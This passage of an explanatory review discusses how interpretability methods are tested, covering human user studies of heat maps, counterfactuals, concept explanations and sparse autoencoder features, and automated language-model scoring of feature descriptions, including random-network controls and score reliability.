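In a harder version, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong and help would have mattered most. Guessing would have given 25%. Kim and colleagues had removed the species names so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. That left nothing to show a group without explanations, so they compared the results with chance.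 The experiment shows how well people could choose answers using the maps, but not whether the maps improve on what a user would normally see.

They also tried the Pointing Game and two similar scores for whether a heat map falls on the right object, and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the classifier's answers. Participants still liked explanations, even though the explanations did not reliably help them notice errors. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6 points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 11 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

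*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used invented animals so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", are made of blocks and differ in leg position. The researchers also made colour predictive when the legs were ambiguous, so that using colour would improve the classifier's accuracy. They could change one attribute of an image at a time and observe the output, so they knew which attributes the classifier depended on. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant.

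A baseline group saw 50 images in a grid, sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to one animal or the other. Another group saw counterfactuals, which are series of images in which an animal gradually changes until the classifier gives a different answer. The third group saw concepts, which are sets of images with highlighted regions representing patterns the method found in the classifier's activations. Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They recruited 240 people and analysed data from 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

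The baseline group got 80.8% of the questions right and the counterfactual group 84.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concept group got only about 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Although the baseline and counterfactual groups had similar averages, they differed widely on individual attributes. Counterfactuals helped more people notice that colour mattered (82% compared with 59%), but fewer realised that the background didn't (79% compared with 96%). The counterfactual method had slightly altered the background in its generated images, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered.

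### Making decisions with advice

In a decision task, participants decide something themselves, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and the AI's answer is only advice. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group sees. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. In a comparison with 4,589 participants, people who received both the AI's answer and an explanation did better on average than people without help. In a second comparison, with 7,706 participants, people who received both did little better on average than people who received only the AI's answer. If a study's only comparison group gets no help, an improvement that came from the AI's answer can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

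Haag also found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an earlier and broader meta-analysis, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, found no significant improvement from explanations.

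Explanations can still change behaviour. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness that a language model wrote for an AI's predictions. The explanations led participants to follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no more accurate on average, even though the AI was usually right. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction were already fairly selective, following it more often when it was correct. Persuading them to follow more predictions would therefore help little if the extra ones were often wrong.

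### What a positive result shows

A positive result shows that an explanation, presented in a particular way, helped a particular group of people with a particular task. Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies and wolves did not carry over to foxes, although the method, the instructions and the kind of participant were the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that success also does not show that the explanation is faithful. In a decision task, an explanation can succeed just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own and the AI is right 80% of the time. Anyone who accepts every AI answer will score 80%, so an invented but convincing reason can raise accuracy by 20 points. In a prediction task, people may succeed because they know the subject, like the birdwatcher, or because the explanation reveals the answer.

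A placebo can rule out some of this. In the husky experiment, people shown placebo maps scored 61.4% in the last round, slightly below those shown no maps. Grad-CAM's advantage must therefore have come from some information the maps conveyed about the classifier, rather than from having something colourful to look at. But the maps could have conveyed that information by pointing roughly at the snow, without being accurate in detail.

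An explanation can be useful even when it describes a model other than the one being explained. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that distinguishes genuine from fake hotel reviews. They asked participants to edit reviews until the classifier changed its answer, without altering the experience the review described. People who had trained without explanations succeeded for 12.4% of the test reviews. Those who had trained with explanations from LIME or a similar method, integrated gradients, did not do better.

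The most successful group, at 31.6%, had seen word weights and a list of indicative words from a simple linear model trained to imitate the classifier. This model agreed with the classifier on 88% of a large set of reviews, so it predicted the classifier's behaviour well. But it only adds up weights for individual words, while BERT processes words in context. The participants had therefore learned something about which words would change the classifier's answer, but very little about how it reaches that answer.

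### What a null result leaves open

A faithful explanation can also fail to help participants. Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier and showed participants its actual weights, so the explanation was correct by construction. Participants predicted the classifier's answers 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them, a difference chance could easily explain. The same weights were very useful for editing, which the prediction task alone would not have shown. While the weights were visible, participants changed the classifier's answer on 37% of reviews, compared with 8% in the group without them.

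An explanation may also fail a user study because of how it is displayed. One of the models in *HIVE* classifies a bird by working through a decision tree with 511 decision points, each comparing part of the photograph with a stored example. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked people to make only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* groups the stored examples by class and hides their activation values, which is not how many such models classify an image. Colin and colleagues argue that simplifying some explanations also makes the comparison between methods unfair, because complexity is something a study should measure. A researcher has to choose between testing the original explanation, which may be unreadable, and an edited one. If the edited version fails, the original might still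 have worked for someone with more time.

Participants may also have had too little training. Some participants in Hase and Bansal's study said that by the time of the test, it was hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training images, and Arora and colleagues put a test question after every two training examples. Sixt and colleagues used three tutorial videos with comprehension questions, and replaced anyone who failed the same questions twice. That makes confusion a less likely cause of a poor result, but the remaining participants all had academic degrees and were probably better at the task than ordinary users. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should directly test how people learn from working with an AI.

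A small study may be unable to detect an effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when the AI's answer to a visual puzzle was wrong, accuracy stayed at 33.7% after an explanation. When the AI's answer was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The odds ratio comparing the effect of explanations in the two cases was 0.83, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 1.86, so the data were compatible with a large difference in either direction.

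There may also be nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues ask how much better a decision-maker could do in the best case. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every input relates to the true answer, and compare its expected score with the inputs, *R_X*, to its score without them, *R_∅*:

*Δ = R_X − R_∅*

In their example, a physician decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and waiting always scores 0.5. With real hospital data, *Δ* was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without any information about the patient, so there was room for improvement. If *Δ* had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped, and a null result would have been due to the task.

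Guo and colleagues also prove that the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation itself. A heat map is computed from the image and the model's prediction, so it can't contain any information about the patient that isn't already in those two. It can only help people notice or use that information, so the benefit depends on the person. An explanation that doesn't help a radiologist might help a student.

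Null results can still be useful. If a large, well-run study finds an effect between −1 and 1 point, it rules out a substantial benefit for those people on that task. A company that had advertised the explanation as an aid for them would have to withdraw the claim, even if the explanation was faithful.

### Simple and expected explanations

These experiments may favour simple explanations, because participants with ten minutes can't absorb a complicated one. There is some evidence for this. Arora and colleagues recount an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the output of a two-variable linear model of house prices but not that of an eight-variable one. Colin and colleagues estimated how complex heat maps were from how well the image files compressed. The simplest maps were the most useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

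The experiments may also favour explanations that people expect, depending on what the researcher measures. People may give high ratings to a map because it confirms what they already think. Tests of prediction are less vulnerable to this bias if the researcher balances correct and incorrect answers. In Colin and colleagues' study, the largest benefit came from maps that helped people discover that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, which few people would expect.

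The usual reply to the objection is that an explanation has failed if nobody can use it. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of handing someone all of a classifier's parameters, which would be completely faithful but no help. The reply is convincing when an explanation is meant for the public or for busy professionals and the study's participants resemble them. It is less convincing when the study shows only that a few dozen people recruited online couldn't use the explanation. Colin and colleagues accept that experts may need different explanations from novices. For example, an engineer with a calculator could use the eight-variable formula to predict every house price the model would give.

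## Why are explanations of internal representations hard to test on people?

The numbers in an activation don't have names, so people can't use them the way the engineer uses the variables in the house-price formula. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a model that sorts news articles into four topics, in which each token's activation is a list of 768 numbers. Nobody could say anything useful about such a list by looking at it, so researchers first turn it into words or pictures and then ask people about those.

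### Judging a rendering

The logit lens makes a language model's activations readable. It takes the step that normally turns the final activation into a prediction and applies it to an earlier layer. Lincroft and colleagues used it on the layer-20 activation for "Tower" and got a list with "France" first and "Paris" third. They call the method an approximation, because later layers may overwrite the top token and information the model uses may not appear near the top. Someone who reads the list and answers "the country" has therefore described the list correctly, but may not have described what the activation encodes.

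To explain an SAE feature, researchers usually show the texts or images that activate it most strongly. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool, SAEfarer, that does this for the news classifier. One feature was most active on phrases about bombs and nuclear weapons, and moderately active on phrases about international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. A person who saw only the strongest examples could reasonably describe the feature as "nuclear weapons" and be wrong about the weaker ones.

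The tool also shows each token with only a few words around it, although the rest of the article can affect how active the feature is. If a user copies one of these snippets into the tool's box for testing new text, the activations may differ from those shown.

A poor result in a test with people is therefore ambiguous, because the feature may not correspond to any human concept, the examples may obscure the concept, or the participants may not know how to read the display. Lincroft and colleagues ran into the last problem in a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students applied the logit lens to their own prompts. The results appeared as a heat map of layers against token positions. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heat maps, and participants had trouble relating the display to what the model was doing.

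The students could still use the technique. One gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:", and found that several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student may have found a stereotype inside the model, but was unsure how to draw a conclusion about its general behaviour from one prompt.

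### Tasks for lay people and experts

Doctors already have to decide whether to order a biopsy, so a researcher can test whether a heat map improves their decisions. Lay people never have to decide anything about a model's internal features, so any task a researcher gives them is invented for the experiment, and the result can't be compared with real use.

Lincroft and colleagues chose learning as the task and recruited 61 people without a background in AI. One group used PatchLens, which lets people read activations through the logit lens and copy them from a run on one prompt to a run on another. The other group used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a small language model. Everyone then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

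The PatchLens group answered 7.44 of the thirteen questions correctly on average, and the other group answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers for the PatchLens group to 0.34 more, so the other tool may have taught people more, but this result isn't enough to establish that. One question relied on the word "weights", which only the other tool explained. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 correct answers out of twelve.

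PatchLens users did experiment more. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. They also rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30), even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Neither the difference in ratings nor the difference in scores was large enough to rule out chance.

This experiment addressed one of the four questions one can ask about an interpretability claim, whether the explanation helps anyone, and did not settle it. It could not have addressed the other three because the test covered language models in general. A participant's score would have been the same whether the layer-20 activation held a city, a country or a monument.

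Experts have tasks that involve features, such as finding out why a classifier makes mistakes, but few people have the necessary training. Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about SAEs. Each session lasted two hours, including 30 minutes for the student to explore the news classifier freely. SAEfarer can rank features by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate them, or by how often the classifier mistakes technology news for business news on those articles.

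The students liked the tool and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had correctly identified the cause of an error. The rankings alone could not have identified the cause, because they show only that a feature and an error tend to occur together. Some students also found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, and they could not tell from the snippets whether the model or the article's official label was wrong. The sessions therefore provide opinions about whether these explanations help, and Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the students may not work like professional practitioners.

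Experts also have expectations about what a feature should look like. Several students doubted the quality of the SAE when they found features they could not interpret, and one said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". That may be right, since Kerrigan and colleagues list several ways to train better ones. But a good SAE would also produce puzzling features if the classifier relied on patterns people have no word for. An expert who assumes that good features are easy to name will blame the SAE whether or not it is at fault.

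### Too many features to check

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how well people understand the features of an image model. They asked about only two features, and participants still needed 25 minutes on average. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained SAEs with 7,680 features on most of the image models they compared. (Colin also led the 2021 experiments with huskies and wolves.) Combining the pace of the first study with the dictionary size of the second gives a rough idea of the cost:

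*25 minutes / 2 features = 12.5 minutes per feature*

*12.5 minutes × 7,680 features = 96,000 minutes = 1,600 hours*

This estimate is an extrapolation across two studies, and neither group proposed such an exercise. It covers one person's answers for each feature of one layer of one model. The larger dictionary of Chiaburu and colleagues, with 12,288 features, would take 2,560 hours. A dictionary of a million features would take about 208,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work.

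A simpler task takes much less time. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues each gave about 35 answers in 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per answer. At that rate, collecting one answer for each of the 7,680 features would take a little over 40 hours, but one person's answer is weak evidence about any particular feature.

Researchers can compare whole models by testing a sample of neurons from each. In a pilot study with 80 neurons of one image model, Colin and colleagues found that the average score of 30 randomly chosen neurons typically differed from the average of all 80 by only about 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing more neurons once each was a better use of participants' time than testing a few repeatedly. Sampling doesn't help a developer who needs to know what one feature represents, for example because a safety monitor depends on it.

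People may also have to consider many features together. In the SAEs of Colin and colleagues, 38 features are active on each patch, a small square of the image that the model treats as a token. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues investigated how many concepts people can handle at once. Their explanations describe an image classifier's answer as a weighted sum of named concepts. For example, a bed and a lamp count towards "bedroom". They divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups checked an image for 8, 16 or 32 concepts and then predicted which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. The fourth saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

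| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not tested | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude, largely from people's stated preferences, that 32 concepts is the upper limit for a useful explanation. When participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers did not test performance with more than 32 concepts. As the number of concepts rose to 32, people took longer and missed more of them, but their predictions of the classifier's answer hardly changed. The results are fairly discouraging about whether the explanations help, regardless of the number of concepts, because people did almost as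 well with the example images and took less time.

The participants also had an easier task than someone interpreting SAE features, because every concept already had an agreed-upon name.

### No correct answer for a description

If a participant looks at a feature's top images and writes "green tables", researchers have no list of correct answers to check this against. They can generate labels automatically, but the labels depend on which images they use. Network Dissection, for example, uses images in which people have marked the objects, and names a neuron after the kind of object that best matches the regions where the neuron is active. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two sets of images, and 60 of the neurons got very different names. One was labeled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. Some of these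 neurons may respond to several things, but either way, neither label could serve as the correct answer for a participant's description.

Chiaburu and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to predict a feature's activity scores, which researchers can look up. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on every square for how active the feature was there. They described what the feature responded to, then scored the squares of ten new photographs. The researchers computed the correlation between these scores and the real ones.

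Most people recognised one feature as branches and the other as water. Their predictions of where each feature would be active were only moderately accurate, with average correlations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. One participant thought the branches feature might have to do with the bird's habitat or its size. Giving a feature a sensible name was evidently not enough to predict its activity exactly.

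This experiment tests whether a description is correct, at least on ten photographs, without needing a reference description to compare it with. It probably overestimates how well people understand the features in the dictionary, because both features tested were among the most active. The researchers also excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or too vague, such as "I don't know". Some of them may not have tried, but "I don't know" is the right answer for a feature that makes no sense to people, and removing such answers will make features look clearer than they are.

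### Choosing between two images

An older type of experiment requires no description. Borowski and colleagues introduced it in 2021, according to Colin and colleagues. Participants saw some images that strongly activated a neuron and some that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly, so someone guessing would be right half the time. Borowski and colleagues found that natural images helped people more than synthetic images designed to activate the neuron. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to compare nine image models, testing 80 neurons or similar units from each, and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

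Colin and colleagues suspected that people could choose correctly without understanding the neuron. In one trial, the strongly activating images gave little idea of what the neuron detected. But the images that barely activated it clearly showed that it did not detect corn, so participants could rule out the new image that resembled them.

To find out how much this mattered, Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000). If the task measured only people's understanding of the neuron, they should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 62 people scored 60.0% (95% interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people scored 53.6% (51.3 to 55.9).

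People could therefore beat chance by elimination, and more easily for one model than for the other. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 seem slightly more interpretable. But when Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline, ViT-B/32 scored higher, at between 26 and 27 points above baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtraction penalises ResNet-50 for having less room to improve, since it starts at 60%. A common alternative is to divide the gain by the room available:

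*ResNet-50: (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5%*

*ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%*

By this calculation the models are practically tied. The control therefore shows convincingly that the original scores are not comparable, but it does not show which model's neurons people understand better. Even with a perfect correction, the task would show only that the examples help people recognise new images that activate a neuron. It would provide little evidence about whether any particular description of the neuron is correct.

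### Where a feature is active and what it represents

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants had no second image to rule out, and compared six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the medium-sized ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models (general-purpose models) of the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

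The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model's image encoder, or the second-to-last for the two supervised models. To choose comparable features, they took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and picked the three features in each model that seemed most important for classifying each photograph. This gave about 5,900 different features. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine photographs on which it is highly active, and heat maps showing where it is active in those photographs.

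In the location task, people clicked the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the description task, they briefly described what the feature represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal amount of time.

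To score a click, the researchers computed a heat map of the new photograph with a method called RISE, which masks random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value no higher than the map's average. The score is

*s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m*

*s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise*

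A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5. The average score for random clicks depends on the map, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. Random clicks average 0.5 if half the pixels are below the map's average brightness, but only 0.35 if the map has a small bright area and 80% of the pixels are below average. This should lower the scores of models whose features are active in small areas, but those models still got the best results.

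More seriously, people might click on the main object in the photograph without understanding the feature. The researchers chose features that were important for classifying photographs, and such features may often be active on the main object. The husky and wolf experiments included a group that saw no heat maps, whose results would have revealed this kind of shortcut. In the new study, Colin and colleagues calculated chance performance from the maps and did not report on a group that clicked without seeing the examples.

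They scored each description for fit and agreement. Fit is the similarity between the description and small crops from the nine photographs, measured with a version of CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Colin and colleagues call this plausibility, but it doesn't measure how convincing people find a description. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. The table shows the median scores, with average confidence in the last column. HSIC is a second heat-map method that the researchers used to score the same clicks again.

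| Model | Location, RISE (%) | Location, HSIC (%) | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

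ViT-B did better than the four foundation models of the same size on all three main measures, but some of the differences are small. The models' median fits all lie between 0.253 and 0.274, and a description of the wrong feature would have a fit of about 0.19.

Confidence was a poor predictor of the other scores. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement and the second-lowest for fit. Hase and Bansal had found something similar when people rated explanations of single predictions. The problem is worse with features, because participants never see the right answer and so can't notice when they are wrong.

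Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed features that are effective but hard for people to understand. They also found that features active in small areas were easier to locate and describe. Across the six models, the correlation was 0.91 for location and 0.99 for fit. Area size is a reasonable explanation because a small area gives people something definite to point at, but the researchers measured it from the same kind of heat map they used to score the clicks.

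The evidence is weaker for their further conclusion that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its ability. With only six models, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.8 in magnitude to reach statistical significance. The correlations between the three interpretability scores and accuracy in classifying images or dividing them into regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. They could reflect chance or a real trade-off that six models are too few to confirm.

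### Machine scores inside a human study

Every score in this study compares a person's answer with a machine's output. The location score uses a RISE heat map, and participants also learned about the feature from RISE heat maps. If RISE consistently marked the wrong part of the image, participants could learn the error from the examples, repeat it on the new photograph, and get a high score.

This is why Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with HSIC. They report that the models ranked in broadly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (*p* = 0.11). ViT-B stayed ahead, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The poor results of DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore seem reliable, while the advantage of ViT-B over DINOv3 and CLIP depends a good deal on the choice of heat map. Both methods alter the image, so they could share some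 errors.

The fit scores come from CLIP, which is also one of the models being tested. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text with images. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with the original ones at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and ViT-B was always the best of the five medium-sized models and SigLIP the worst. But CLIP, the best of the four foundation models in the original scoring, fell behind both versions of DINO when a model called BLIP did the scoring. Using larger or smaller crops did not change the order of the models.

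Colin and colleagues accept that this is a proxy. The vision models can't reliably indicate whether a sentence matches one of their features, so the researchers used the same judge for all six and argue that its biases therefore affect every model equally. That may not hold if, for instance, the judge is better at matching the names of objects than descriptions of textures, which would favour models whose features correspond to objects.

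They also checked whether the SAEs could have caused the result. SigLIP's SAE reconstructed activations best but had some of the least interpretable features, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain it. When they trained a second SAE for each model from a different random starting point, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a counterpart in the second SAE. Counting only these features changed the location scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models remained ahead.

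With these qualifications, the location task measures how well people can predict where a feature will be active. The description task gives partial evidence of whether their descriptions are correct. Agreement among people is weaker evidence, because people who see the same misleading examples can all give the same wrong description.

### Understandable features that the model ignores

None of these experiments can show that a model uses a feature. If someone randomized the weights in every layer after the one being studied, the model would stop working, but the feature would still be active in the same places on the same images. Participants would see the same examples, click on the same spots and write the same descriptions, so their scores would not change.

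Colin and colleagues chose features that seemed important for classification, but they calculated that importance for a simple classifier they had trained on top of each model, without using participants' answers. In the SAEfarer sessions, people could see the news classifier's predictions next to each feature, which showed only a correlation. PatchLens lets people intervene on a model, but the evidence is the change in the model's output, which occurs whether or not the user understands it.

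Experiments with people are better suited to comparing ways of displaying the same features, as Borowski and colleagues did with natural and synthetic images. A display is supposed to improve people's performance, and researchers can measure that without knowing what a neuron truly means. They can also compare the features of different models if they measure separately for each model how well people do without useful examples. A developer could use such results to decide which display to put in a tool, or which of two equally accurate models will be easier to inspect.

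## Can language models replace human judges?

Checking every feature of an SAE would take people far too long, so researchers usually have language models write and test the descriptions. Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers soon applied it to SAE features. The resulting automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a description to predict when a feature is active.

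### From examples to a score

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs and uses such a score to evaluate them. One example is a feature active on words like "round" and "circular". The researchers run a language model on two million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then show 15 of the resulting snippets to a second language model, the explainer, with each active word and its activation strength marked. The word "round" in a phrase about a bowl has a strength of 55.5. The explainer replies in one short sentence that the feature responds to words for round or circular shapes.

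Another language model, the scorer, gets this description and 15 new snippets without their activations. It lists the snippets where it expects the feature to be active, and the researchers compare the list with the real activations. One snippet mentions the eleventh round of a competition. The description doesn't specify whether this sense of "round" counts, so the scorer has to guess.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four of the scores that researchers have based on such predictions. Simulation is the original score, from Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts how active the feature will be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their own version in the same way, but the prompt they print asks for only one number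 per text.

Detection is cheaper because the scorer only has to say whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. With yes-or-no answers, this works out as

*detection = (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected) / 2*

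A scorer that accepts 9 of 10 active texts and rejects 8 of 10 inactive ones gets 0.85.

Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The scorer receives texts with some tokens marked, correctly in some and incorrectly in others, and classifies the marks in each text as right or wrong. A description like "texts about geometry" might score well on detection but badly on fuzzing.

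Purity measures whether strong activations are reserved for the described concept. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and rank the rest from most to least active for the feature. For each text that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of texts at that rank or higher that express it, and average these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts express the concept, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92.

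All these scores depend on which texts the researchers choose. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues used the 10 texts on which a feature was most active and 10 random texts on which it was inactive. Few random texts mention shapes of any kind, so the description "shapes" would probably score about as well as "round shapes". The test would need texts about squares to distinguish the two descriptions.

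### Agreement with people

Jin and colleagues compared their scorer, GPT-5-mini, with three people on 30 features. Each person wrote a description from the same examples and then made 450 predictions, 15 per feature. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. Some of this agreement is expected simply because both are usually right. If a person and a model were each right 92% of the time, which is close to the average score of the SAEs in question, they would agree on about 85% of the snippets even if they made their mistakes independently.

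The scores for whole features agreed less well, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three people. Each feature's score depends on only 15 predictions, so one different answer changes it by almost 0.07, which is a large change when most features score above 0.9.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared people and models on a task that uses no feature descriptions. The rater sees five short texts with some words highlighted. Four of them activate a feature to a similar degree, and the rater has to find the intruder, which does not activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features of a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other texts activated the feature most strongly.

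Features that were hard for people were largely also hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Claude usually did somewhat worse than the human raters, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. The choice of model matters, since the correlation with human accuracy was 0.84 for Claude but only 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

The human raters were Paulo and Belrose, who know what SAE features tend to look like. On a smaller set of 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. The larger models also agreed more closely with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share biases that people don't have, but the human scores were also noisier, because people saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and the models saw 100.

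Both comparisons support using a capable model instead of a person to recognise a pattern in texts, although the same examples could mislead both the model and the person.

### A network that has learned nothing

If a score measures what a network has learned, a network with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were before training.

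Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The smaller trained models scored higher than their randomised versions, consistent with an earlier study of one-layer models by Bricken and colleagues.

As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance, so fuzzing can at least detect when there is no pattern to describe.

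A random network does have patterns, because it processes the word "round" in much the same way each time. An SAE can find a feature for that word, and an explainer can describe it correctly. To see whether the random networks' features were simpler, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *pₜ* is the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

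*H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ*

A feature that is active only on "round" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on "round", "circular", "spherical" and "cylindrical" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may therefore have been accurate, but a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same evaluation on a randomised network, a check similar to the control task for probes, and also measuring how abstract the features are.

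### Different scores for the same feature

Even when researchers only want to know how well a description fits, the score can change with details of the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger open model, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time, comparing four collections of text, five random draws of ten examples from the 100 on which a feature was most active, two explainers, and three rewordings of each description.

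To measure consistency, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

*ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)*

Here *σ²_between* is the variance between features and *σ²_within* is the variance between repeated scores for the same feature. If the standard deviation is 0.10 between features and 0.05 between repeated scores, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

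| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
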